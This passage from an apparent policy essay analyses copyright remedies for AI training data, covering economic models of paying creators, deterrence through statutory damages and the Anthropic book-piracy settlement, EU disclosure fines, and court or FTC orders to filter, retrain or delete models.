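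This is probably the strongest economic argument for damages in training large models, but much of it depends on the assumptions. Gans assumes that a court can observe every creator's loss exactly, although proving that a particular copy caused a loss is one of the hardest parts of a real case. The model also assumes that the developer can easily pay. In the paper's example formulas, the developer earns at least 0.5 before damages and owes at most about 0.06. Finally, the model assumes that nobody can form a collecting society, which would bring back the negotiation that Gans rules out.

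Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, model creators and AI developers over time to study whether developers should pay for training data. Free training can benefit everyone when there is already plenty of data, but it can hurt creators and consumers when data is scarce and developers depend on new work. With scarce data, free training may be the better policy only if the law gives AI output weak copyright protection. Either an injunction or a well-chosen royalty could restore creators' income in this setting, so the model gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

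Dai and colleagues compare free use with giving each creator the right to refuse, and conclude that both fail. Free use leaves creators unpaid, and individual rights fail even when contracts cost nothing, because a dominant AI company can push the price down.

To see how, suppose each extra unit of quality in a writer's essays is worth $10 to the only developer buying them. The first unit costs the writer $1 to produce, the second $2, and so on. The developer makes the most profit by offering $5 a unit, and the writer then produces five units, although each of the first nine is worth more than it costs. The total gain is $35 instead of $45. Dai and colleagues also find an "originality penalty", in which the developer underpays the most original creators by the widest margin because it prefers representative data. When they extend their analysis over time, good models lead people to rely on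 AI when they write, which makes their work more alike and the models trained on it worse.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together. In the example, the developer would pay the full $10 for each unit, so the writer would produce nine, and a separate fixed sum would divide the gain between the two sides. This restores efficiency if everybody has full information and the intermediary serves its members faithfully. Because these are large assumptions, they present the solution as a benchmark.

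The result weakens the case for individual injunctions as a way to support small creators, since a right to refuse is worth little to someone who cannot afford to use it. The result does not apply to an owner like Warner, which faced a developer that had already trained its AI. The model also does not test a price set by a court. In principle, such a price would also stop the developer from dictating terms, but the court would have to know what quality is worth, which the intermediary is assumed to know.

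*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells both creators' work and AI content trained on it, as the photography sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. It finds that when the platform has to pay for training data, the weaker of two creators stops selling her own work and only supplies data.

An invented example that follows the model shows why. Suppose 100 customers can buy a picture from a strong photographer or a weaker one, or generate one with AI for $7, which is exactly what a generated picture is worth to them. Each photographer gets half the revenue from her own pictures. If the photographers' pictures cost $4 each, the strong photographer sells 40, the weaker one sells 20, and 40 customers use the AI. The weaker photographer earns $40, which is exactly what it costs her to stay on the platform.

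The platform would like to charge more for pictures, because it keeps all of the AI revenue and only half of the rest. But if the price rose, the weaker photographer would leave and take her training data with her, so her right to leave protects her sales.

Suppose a law makes the platform share half of its AI revenue with the photographers who supply data. The platform can raise the price of pictures to $7.50 without losing any customers. The strong photographer sells five, the weaker one sells none, and 95 customers use the AI. The weaker photographer now gets about $166 for her data, and the strong one gets about $185 in all, up from $80. Customers are worse off, since most now pay the full value of what they buy, and the platform's income falls from $400 to about $351.

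Luo and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Payment raises creators' income and the total gain but lowers the benefit to consumers, and the AI gets no better or cheaper. The effect persists when the AI is moderately hard to prompt, but if prompting is hard enough, customers return to the creators. If the money is divided by contribution to quality instead of equally, a weak creator may earn too little to stay.

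This argument concerns how payment affects creators' jobs, and it holds whether the payment comes from a licence or a court. The paid photographers in the model can already refuse to let the platform train on their work, but they choose not to, so stronger injunctions would not bring back the lost sales. The result also depends on the platform setting the price of the creators' work. A newspaper sets its own subscription price, so an AI company that pays for the newspaper's archive cannot drive away readers in this way.

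## Would having to pay afterwards stop developers from taking first?

Damages won't deter a developer that expects never to pay, even if courts measure owners' losses perfectly. Many owners will never find out that a developer copied their work, so they won't sue. Economists have worked out how far damages should exceed the harm to make up for undetected cases. Statutory damages could provide this extra amount in American copyright law, and the Anthropic books settlement is their largest test so far against an AI developer.

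### Prices and sanctions

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes two reasons for making people pay. According to a 1985 summary on the Cato Institute's website, a price is money the law charges for something it permits, and a sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. A road toll is a price, while a fine for drunk driving is a sanction, since paying the fine doesn't make drunk driving permissible.

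A sanction makes the cost jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. Most people stay well clear of the line, so a moderate change in the penalty affects few of them, but moving the line changes their behavior a lot. When the law charges a price instead, many people are close to indifferent, so a small change in the price affects what some of them do. If developers paid $5 for each book they trained on, raising the charge to $6 would make them drop some books. Raising a $150,000 penalty for pirating a book to $160,000 would have almost no effect.

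Cooter advised officials to use a sanction when they know how people should behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the conduct is best. A sanction suits book piracy fairly well, because the developer could have bought copies and nobody needs to work out how much piracy is best. Neither suits training on the open web, because nobody knows how much of it is best and the harm to each owner is very hard to measure.

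Cooter suggested distinguishing prices from sanctions by what makes the amount vary. A price varies with the harm, regardless of the payer's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on whether the payer meant to do wrong. American statutory damages are mostly a sanction by this test, because the maximum rises if the infringement was wilful and owners need not prove any loss. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, jurors may also consider the need to deter and penalise.

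Companies can still treat a sanction as a price. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* describes an AI industry that has treated large-scale scraping as a cost of doing business. Whether that makes sense for a developer depends on how likely the developer is to have to pay.

### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

Let H be the harm from copying a work, D the damages a court would award, and p the probability that the owner discovers the copying, sues and wins. The developer expects to pay p × D. It will take the harm fully into account if that equals H:

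p × D = H, so D = H / p

To deter harmful copying, damages should equal the harm (H) divided by the probability that the developer will have to pay (p). Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If H is $100 and p is 0.1, damages should be $1,000. If the court awards only $100, the developer expects to pay $10, so it will copy a work that is worth $11 to it and leave society $89 worse off.

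Damages of H/p make the developer pay for the harm on average, but they don't necessarily make it ask first. Suppose the developer would gain $300 from the work and the owner wants $150 for a licence. With damages of $1,000, taking the work costs $100 on average, so the developer takes it. The licence is cheaper only if damages exceed $1,500, and taking the work is unprofitable only if they exceed $3,000. A legislature that wants owners to keep the power to refuse therefore has to set damages at a larger multiple of the harm than one that only wants developers to cover the harm.

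In the United States, p is small for most training data because developers rarely say what they trained on. Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and the authors sued in August 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), the judge ordered Anthropic to hand over its own data on the titles, authors and publishers of the books, which the authors' lawyers needed for their list. A developer that keeps poor records may do better. Anthropic had also downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3, but the judge left these out of the class because they lacked metadata, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) explains. (Metadata here means details such as titles and standard book numbers.)

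The settlement gives a rough idea of p once a developer has been through a major lawsuit. Anthropic's lawyers put the number of different works at about five million, and the settlement covered 482,460, or slightly less than one in ten. Spread over all five million, the $1.5 billion comes to $300 a book. That is ten times the harm if the harm was one lost sale at $30, but 6% of it if the harm was a lost licence at the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins received. Some owners outside the settlement may still sue, which would raise these figures. But a developer deciding whether to copy would also have to allow for the chance of never being sued, which lowers the expected payment.

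### Do courts need the multiplier?

Craswell (1999) argued in *Deterrence and Damages* that the multiplier is almost never necessary. The formula assumes that p, the chance of having to pay, stays the same whatever the developer does, but people who commit worse offences are usually more likely to have to pay.

Suppose a developer that copies one archive does $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of having to pay, while one that copies two does $200 of harm and has a 20% chance. Under the traditional formula, a court would multiply the harm by ten in the first case and by five in the second. If the court instead multiplied it by 3⅓ in both cases, the developer would expect to pay $33 for copying one archive and $133 for copying two. Copying the second archive would then cost the developer $100, which equals the harm it causes, though the developer would still pay too little for the first. Craswell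 concluded that a single multiplier for all defendants should usually be lower than the traditional formula implies.

He also noted that deterrence depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to be found out. One well-publicised case can therefore deter other developers without any change in the law, if it convinces them that authors' lawyers will find out what they took.

Statutory damages do little to discourage additional copying of the same work, because an owner gets one award for each work, however many times the defendant infringed it. If a developer that has already pirated a book copies the file into ten more training sets, the owner gets no additional award, although the jury may choose a higher amount within the statutory range.

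### From $362 million to $72 billion

Congress set a range instead of a multiplier. The table applies the range to the books in the settlement.

| Amount per book | When it applies | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Lowest award if the infringement was innocent | $96 million |
| $750 | Lowest ordinary award | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement, before lawyers' fees | $1.5 billion |
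| $30,000 | Highest ordinary award | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Highest award if the infringement was wilful | $72.4 billion |

The highest possible total is 200 times the ordinary minimum. The jury instruction lists factors such as the owner's lost revenue and the infringer's profits, but gives no formula for combining them. Jurors may consider deterrence, but they are not instructed to estimate how likely the defendant was to escape liability.

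Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum award and 2% of the maximum. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Alsup had described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases, so the authors did well by that standard.

### How a class action produces a settlement

The authors needed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic's lawyers opposed it, arguing that authors could sue separately because Congress designed statutory damages to make each case worth bringing, according to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. Judge Alsup thought that without a class there would probably be no case, since few authors could match Anthropic's resources.

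Anthropic also objected that the potential damages were "ruinous". At $150,000 each, five million books would come to $750 billion. Judge Alsup replied that appeal court precedent barred him from refusing to certify a class because the total was large, and that Congress had chosen the amounts. He wrote that otherwise, "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity".

This answer makes sense as deterrence, but Congress wrote the statute for much smaller cases. When one infringer copies a few works, a wide range lets a jury fit the award to the facts. When the same range applies to half a million works, even a small chance of a high award can account for most of the expected total. If Anthropic had expected a 98% chance of the minimum award and a 2% chance of the maximum, the average award would have been about $1.8 billion, more than it paid to settle. Anthropic also had to consider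 that the maximum might have destroyed the company.

The authors also faced risks in continuing the case. Anthropic had asked the appeals court to overturn the class, and both sides had finished their written arguments on that request when they settled. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement, said a verdict of several billion dollars might have exceeded constitutional limits on awards. The $3,100 a book was therefore not an estimate of the harm or of the chance that a developer would escape liability.

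The class action did greatly raise the chance of payment for the books it covered. The administrator's notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of them, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3%. The administrator expected its work to cost about $15 million, or $31 a book. This is useful evidence for the argument about transaction costs, because it shows that an administrator can cheaply find and pay the owners of almost half a million works when those works have standard numbers and registrations, which most blogs and photographs lack.

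### Who gets only ordinary damages

Copyright owners can claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, Congress had stopped requiring registration for published works in 1976 and wanted to give owners a reason to register anyway. Owners who did not register in time can still seek an injunction, actual damages and the infringer's profits. The rule also applies to foreign works.

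Several Italian publishers objected that Anthropic's settlement left out their books. The judge overruled them, noting that the settlement does not affect claims over works outside its list. To pursue those claims, however, the publishers would have to prove their losses and pay their own lawyers. The settlement also excludes newer books. The Association of American Publishers told its members that nothing published or registered after July 2022 could qualify, because Anthropic had finished downloading by then.

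Statutory damages therefore multiply the payment for the wrong works. A developer is most likely to escape paying for material that nobody registered, such as forum posts, personal blogs and amateur photographs, and for these the law offers only compensation. If the harm to the owner is $2 and the chance of having to pay is one in a thousand, the developer expects to pay a fifth of a cent. Books from large American publishers are much easier to trace, and their owners get the $750 minimum. Congress could improve matters by letting a collecting society claim statutory damages for unregistered works at a much lower rate, such as $5 each.

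### A quarter's revenue or eight days'

Anthropic agreed to settle in the third quarter of 2025, when its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, slightly less than the settlement payment. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November, so the same payment would equal about eight days of revenue.

The payment looks small next to revenue, but that doesn't show it was too low. Under the multiplier rule, damages depend on the harm and the chance of escaping liability, not on the defendant's wealth. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) criticised American courts on this basis for paying so much attention to how rich a defendant is. Revenue matters more if the aim is to stop developers from taking works without permission, since the penalty then has to exceed what they gain. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*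 (Cooter) argued that a court should typically impose the minimum punishment needed to deter the wrong. That minimum rises as AI companies earn more from each round of training.

Polinsky and Shavell also warned that punishing a company often fails to punish the employees responsible, because shareholders and customers bear the cost. Their warning applies less to Anthropic than to an old public company, because one of Anthropic's co-founders did the early downloading himself.

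### A loan from the authors

Anthropic also had the books for years before it paid. Critics of damages say a developer that trains now and pays later has in effect borrowed the licence fee from creators at low cost and without their permission.

Five years passed between Anthropic's first large download, in June 2021, and final approval of the settlement in July 2026. At an interest rate of 8%, $1.5 billion paid in 2026 was worth about $1 billion in 2021. Investors in a new technology company expect a much higher return because it will probably fail. At 30%, the payment was worth only about $400 million in 2021, or $840 a book. Anthropic could not have paid even that in 2021, since the first funding round it announced that May was for $124 million. As in Sidak's example, the owners shared the risk of failure without being paid for it.

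Interest could be added to the multiplier rule. If r is the yearly interest rate and t the number of years until payment, the developer should owe

D = H × (1 + r)^t / p

If H is $100, p is 0.1 and the wait is five years, damages would rise from $1,000 to about $1,470 at an annual rate of 8%, or about $3,710 at 30%.

Whether the loan was cheap depends on what Anthropic owed in 2021. If it owed a licence fee of $5,000 a title, it got an excellent deal. If it owed only the price of a copy, as Judge Alsup's ruling on bought books implies, then the authors got $3,100 for a book that Anthropic could have bought for perhaps $30, which is far more than the price plus any reasonable interest. The loan argument is therefore strongest against a rule that awards an ordinary licence fee years late, with nothing added for the delay.

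### The case that damages are already too high

A very large penalty does no harm if people can easily tell what the law forbids, because they can avoid the penalty by obeying. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about fault-based rules, and add that it doesn't hold when courts make mistakes. It also doesn't hold when nobody knows exactly what is forbidden, as with American developers while fair use remains unsettled.

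Suppose training on a million registered works would gain a developer $50 million and cost the owners $10 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will find the training unlawful. At the statutory minimum of $750 a work, it would then owe $750 million, so its expected loss is $75 million and it does not train, even though the training is probably lawful and would do more good than harm. If the court treated the infringement as innocent and awarded $200 a work, the expected loss would be $20 million and the developer would go ahead. But American law generally rules out that reduction if the copies carried a copyright notice, as most published books do.

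A larger company that would gain $500 million from the same works would train anyway, which is the best reason to think that statutory damages favour rich firms. It could also afford to settle. The effect on the smallest firms is less clear. A start-up with only $20 million cannot lose more than that, however many works it copies, so the 10% risk has an expected cost of at most $2 million. Some start-ups will take that risk, and others will be unable to get funding while a lawsuit is possible. Ross Intelligence could not get funding once Thomson Reuters had sued it.

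Litigation also costs money whoever wins. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) showed that damages equal to the harm are no longer the right amount when lawsuits are costly. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge cut this by roughly $86 million.

### Do such payments serve the purpose of copyright?

A month after the settlement received preliminary approval, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib made a more basic objection in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that copyright exists to get people to produce new ideas, and that supporting artists is a job for the welfare state.

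Their main argument is that there is no strong economic reason to let poets charge for AI training, whether the AI writes good poems or bad ones. If its poems are bad, people will keep buying human ones, so poets need no protection. If its poems are good, the public can have plenty of cheap poetry, and the state has no reason to protect human poets from the competition. They recommend a universal basic income for people who lose work to AI, because customer service workers are losing jobs too and have no copyright to sue over. If AI companies need new human writing, they can pay people to produce it, as they already pay people to label data.

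They accept that the dilemma has exceptions. AI might copy any existing style well but be unable to invent one, and free training could then leave nobody with a reason to develop new styles. In that case, they suggest protecting only provably novel works.

The dilemma also leaves out the middle case, where AI is good enough to take half of a poet's sales but still writes worse poems than she does. She might then stop writing even though readers would have preferred her poems. In Yang and Zhang's model, a similar danger arises when new data is scarce. Paying people directly for new writing would help only if AI companies wanted the same writing as readers.

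The argument against payment is stronger for old books, because Anthropic's payment comes too late to encourage anyone to write them. It may still affect what authors expect to earn from their next books. But Goldstein and Salib mostly argue against charging for training, and the settlement was for pirated copies. They say that people must pay for a copy of a work if they want to read it. The idea that copyright should reward writing is hard to use in defense of an AI company that didn't buy its copies.

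### What developers have changed

In 2024 Anthropic stopped pirating books and began buying printed copies to scan. Its chief executive and its head of training had first discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen, a pirate library. The change had a drawback, because Anthropic's models had performed worse once it stopped training on pirated copies. If Anthropic made the decision before authors sued it in August 2024, their lawsuit cannot explain the change, but writers had been suing OpenAI and Meta since 2023, and Anthropic probably noticed.

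Anthropic also told the court that neither of the pirate libraries in the settlement was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Because the settlement covers only past conduct, Anthropic would face a new lawsuit if it pirated books again.

An author earns at most one royalty when a developer buys a printed book, and none if the copy is second-hand. The threat of damages appears to have stopped Anthropic's piracy without leading it to license books for training, as one would expect under Judge Alsup's reading of the law.

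Evidence from licences is harder to interpret. Udio and Suno signed licences with record companies after facing claims for statutory damages. But OpenAI had signed with News Corp, and HarperCollins had licensed its books, before any AI company had paid a large settlement. These earlier deals may reflect fear of lawsuits, a wish for better data, or both.

Disclosure in the United States has hardly improved. In July 2026, newspapers were still accusing OpenAI of hiding what it could find in its training data. TollBit's figures on bots that ignored robots.txt were rising in mid-2025, but they end before the Anthropic settlement.

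New lawsuits over the same pirate libraries have followed. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, complaining that the settlement paid only about 2% of the statutory maximum. In January 2026 the music publishers filed a second case against Anthropic, which grew out of what the authors' lawsuit had revealed about its downloads. These cases show that p rises after the first successful case, since evidence from one lawsuit helps the next group of owners. They concern past copying, so they are not evidence that developers still pirate.

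### Fines for keeping quiet

Governments can also raise p directly by making developers disclose what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money goes to the public budget rather than to authors.

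This is a good use of a sanction in Cooter's terms, because officials know exactly what companies should publish but cannot measure the harm from each omission. Disclosure could also reduce the need for higher damages. If it raised p from 0.1 to 0.4, the damages needed for $100 of harm would fall from $1,000 to $250.

The summary is too general to have that effect for most individual owners. Under the Commission's template, companies name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies list fewer. A newspaper will probably be able to find its own site there, but a novelist will not learn whether the company used her book unless the book came from a dataset whose contents are public.

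A company may also prefer to pay the fine. With a turnover of €10 billion, the most it could pay is €300 million, which is less than the minimum statutory damages for the books in the Anthropic settlement. If an honest summary would reveal a pirate library to American lawyers, publishing no summary could be cheaper. In such cases the Commission has a stronger power: it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

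The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to models already on sale from 2 August 2027. The Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the threat of fines works. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act gives an early indication of companies' attitudes. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to keep their crawlers away from known pirate sites. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

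## When should a model be deleted, retrained or filtered?

A court that finds a model unlawful has options short of deleting it. It can order the developer to block certain answers, delete some files, leave a work out of the next model or withdraw the current one from sale. For a leading language model, the mildest of these orders costs about as much as a small engineering project, and the harshest could put the company out of business. American regulators have made companies destroy models since 2019, but those models were tiny by today's standards, and lawyers disagree about whether the practice makes sense for large ones.

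### Seven possible orders

The table runs from the mildest order to the harshest. It assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

| Order | Harm it ends | Cost to the developer | Who else it hurts | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain outputs | Most copies reaching users | Low | Users whose lawful requests the filter refuses | Prompts, which can expose a failure but cannot prove success |
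| Delete the dataset | Further use or leaks of the stored files | Low, if the developer can buy replacements | Other owners who need the files as evidence | An audit, though a hidden copy is hard to find |
| Bar future training | Use in later models | Finding the copies, and doing without the work | Hardly anyone | An audit of each new dataset against a list of works |
| Remove the work at the next retraining | Whatever the weights retain, after a delay | Little more than finding the copies | Hardly anyone | The same audit, plus a deadline |
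| Retrain now | The same, some months sooner | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Users, if the old model goes offline | An audit of the dataset and training logs |
| Withdraw the model | All use by the public | The model's remaining profits | Every customer, and firms that built products on it | Easy for public use, hard for private use |
| Destroy the model | Private use as well | The same, plus whatever the weights were worth in-house | The same people, permanently | A sworn statement, since backups are easy to hide |

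Filters are cheap partly because a company can apply the same one to many models and vary it by country, as Jevan Hutson, a lawyer who writes about model deletion, said in an interview with the University of Washington School of Law. A developer could block nine songs only in Germany. But a filter doesn't help an owner who objects to the training itself.

Deleting a dataset may destroy the best proof of what the developer copied. It may also remove a reference copy that the developer needs to run a filter. A court could avoid both problems by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy.

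An order to leave a work out at the next retraining needs a deadline. Developers often release several models from one long training run, changing only the shorter tuning that follows. Without a deadline, a developer could keep releasing new versions for a long time without having to remove the work. A court could also order a filter or an approximate unlearning method until the developer retrains. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar plan for personal data, in which a company approximately deletes the data at once and retrains when that is cheaper.

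In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to make immediate retraining cheaper. The developer saves the weights often during training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before that source was used and retrains from there. This would save almost nothing for most large models, because developers shuffle their data. If 1,000 articles fall at random points in a training run, the first appears, on average, about a thousandth of the way through, so the developer has to repeat the other 99.9%.

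The idea works much better for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to one job. A company that fine-tuned a general model on pirated medical textbooks could go back to the general model and lose only the fine-tuning.

The public loses access to a model whether it is withdrawn or destroyed, but a developer that only withdraws it can still use it privately. The Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that an existing model can help to train the next one, for instance by generating examples. Withdrawal lets the developer keep this advantage, but it also keeps the model available to sell if the two sides later agree on a licence.

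### Once anyone can download the weights

Most of these orders become much less effective once a developer has published the weights, because American court orders generally do not bind people who were not part of the lawsuit. Users can keep the old model and run it without a filter.

The court can still order the developer to destroy its own copies, stop using the model and stop distributing it. It can also order the developer to tell third parties to delete theirs. In one of the American cases described below, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to direct third parties to delete images and algorithms. Telling third parties to delete copies works for a few contractors with known addresses, but not when a model has been downloaded anonymously millions of times.

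Wilf-Townsend thinks that publishing a model's weights could count for or against an order to delete the model. Deletion would help the owner less, since the harm would continue anyway, but refusing to order it would reward the developer for making the harm worse. The concern about rewarding the developer seems the weaker one, because the court can award higher damages instead. It should do so, since the owner has permanently lost any chance of removing the work. Otherwise a developer that feared an injunction could escape most of its effect by publishing the weights.

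### What the Federal Trade Commission ordered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered the first model deletion in 2019. The order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users to target advertisements. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, even in part. Several later settlements used similar wording.

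| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Turned on face recognition without asking most users, and kept the photos of people who had left | Those photos, and all models built with users' photos and videos | Express consent before using face recognition |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a diet app for children (2022) | Collected health information from children without their parents' permission | The data, within 30 days unless parents consented, and any algorithms derived from it | A $1.5 million penalty |
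| Ring, a maker of home cameras (2023) | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Recordings, and models built from them unless deletion was technically infeasible | A payment |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Images, and algorithms developed from them | No face recognition for surveillance for five years |

These models all did narrow jobs, though the FTC's complaints give little detail about their size. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's system used tens of thousands of images. Everalbum combined millions of faces from its users' photos with public datasets. Face recognition models of that period typically had tens of millions of weights, while Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion. A company with lawful photos to train on could probably have replaced one of these face recognition models for thousands of dollars.

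Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion was reasonable in the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases because the models seem to have got most or all of their value from the unlawful data. The FTC was more lenient with Amazon in 2023. It accused the company of keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train its Alexa assistant. It let Amazon keep the models it had already built, but barred it from making or improving models in future with recordings it should have deleted.

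Deletion appealed to the FTC partly because the agency often cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, but an order to destroy a model still imposes a real loss. Companies agreed to these orders in settlements, so no judge has had to decide whether the FTC may impose one on a company that fights it.

Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion is often the wrong remedy, partly because regulators began using it against models whose use, rather than creation, had caused the harm. Rite Aid's customers, for example, suffered because staff acted on bad matches, and a system with a lawful set of photos could have made the same mistakes.

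The FTC now seems to be losing interest in deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view deletions as "the more extreme measures", although he kept all options open. On the same day in March 2026, the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train face recognition. That settlement required no payment or deletion, and a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion either. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the complaint had shown no violation and the order burdened AI innovation. That order had banned a review-writing service and did not involve deleting models.

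Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted three million photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The company did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

Checks on compliance with the earlier orders were not much stronger. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, wrote its own compliance report and said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* describes the FTC's decision to make that report public.

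South Korea's privacy regulator has gone further than the FTC does now. In January 2025 it ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether Apple customers were likely to have enough money for their purchases (PIPC 2025). Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had supplied data on millions of users without proper consent, including Android users who were not Apple customers. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple but not Alipay. A Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026 (Sung 2026). As in the FTC's early cases, the model had a single purpose and could not have been built without the data.

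### The copyright power to destroy

American copyright owners can seek destruction without the FTC. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced.

A language model could fall under either part. It could be an infringing copy if its weights have memorised the work, or the equivalent of a printing plate if users can make it produce the work. Read literally, the second part covers any model that can reproduce one protected poem, whatever else the model does, and it would also cover a photocopier. The real limit is the judge's discretion. Wilf-Townsend says judges apply the *eBay* test here, as they do for other permanent injunctions.

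By February 2024, four of the 16 copyright lawsuits against generative AI developers had asked for model destruction, according to Samuelson's *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (2024). The New York Times made the broadest request. It had sued only OpenAI and Microsoft, but its wording would also cover other companies' models. Thomson Reuters made a similar request against Ross Intelligence. Because Thomson Reuters won on appeal in September 2026, the trial court could become the first to rule on such a request, although the software at issue has been offline since 2021.

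Samuelson saw three obstacles. The first is that a dataset and a model are separate, and different organisations may make them. Copying works into a dataset might infringe copyright even if the model does not, and courts had so far refused to treat a product as tainted because someone infringed copyright while developing it. She added that models do not usually contain recognisable passages from their training data. The Munich court has since found nine songs in OpenAI's models, so this obstacle is weaker for works that a model has memorised but remains for the rest.

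The other obstacles are that nobody can recall a model that is already public, and that judges can refuse to order deletion. They might refuse because the dataset includes lawful material, because the developer has invested money in the model, or because deletion would harm the public. These reasons weigh more heavily for a general language model than for a music generator or a legal search engine.

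A court could also rely on the words "other reasonable disposition" to transfer a small model to the owner whose archive it was built on, as it could hand over a stock of pirated books. This seems sensible where one owner supplied nearly all the data, but unworkable where thousands of owners contributed.

### Does unlawful training taint a model for good?

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that making a model unlearn a work does not remove the developer's liability, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the work. They argue that this holds even if the model gives exactly the answers it would have given had it never seen the work. Many AI researchers assume instead that a model is acceptable once it stops producing the disputed material. Unlearning might still reduce the penalty, as returning a stolen car may earn a thief a lighter sentence.

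They are right about liability, but that does little to determine the remedy. Courts usually order payment for a completed wrong. They order people to stop or destroy things mainly to prevent further harm, and a model that behaves as if it had never seen a novel does no further harm to the novelist by containing it. Similarly, a thief who has returned a car owes compensation and perhaps a fine, but a court would not usually make him give up the job he drove it to.

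Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that the weights may themselves be copies for as long as someone could extract the work by technical means, even if the model has a filter. They cite a 1998 American ruling that files of numbers infringed copyright because a video game used them to recreate protected material. This is a good argument against relying on a filter, and the Munich court reasoned in much the same way. But the argument applies only to what a model has memorised. If unlearning worked as perfectly as they assume, it would leave nothing to extract.

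Their remaining argument is that deleting the dataset can leave a developer with an unfair advantage. A developer that trains on restricted material gets a better model sooner, and it keeps the customers and experience it gained even if it later deletes the files. If the worst it faces is an order to delete the dataset, taking the material is a sensible business decision. They conclude that remedies may, in some cases, have to extend to the model itself.

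This is their strongest point, but the precedents they rely on support more moderate remedies than destruction. In trade secret law, an injunction to cancel a head start normally lasts about as long as the head start would have. They also cite *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940) for the surrender of profits. In that case, the Supreme Court approved an award of a fifth of the profits from a film that had copied a play, because the rest came from other factors, such as the film's stars. By the same logic, a developer should hand over the part of its gain that came from the work it trained on.

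Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful item requires deleting the whole model. Under that rule, OpenAI could lose its main product over a single 500-word blog post. He argues that nobody would invest in large models on those terms, even if society would be much better off with them. Owners with tiny claims could also demand enormous settlements.

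He proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If a small part did, the judge should order deletion only for some further reason, such as deliberate lawbreaking or serious continuing harm, and only after considering filters, unlearning and fees.

He compares the problem to a building that extends slightly over a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about it. If the builder did know, courts are much more willing to order removal, which should worry any developer that downloaded books from a pirate library.

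### A hundred novels and a music generator

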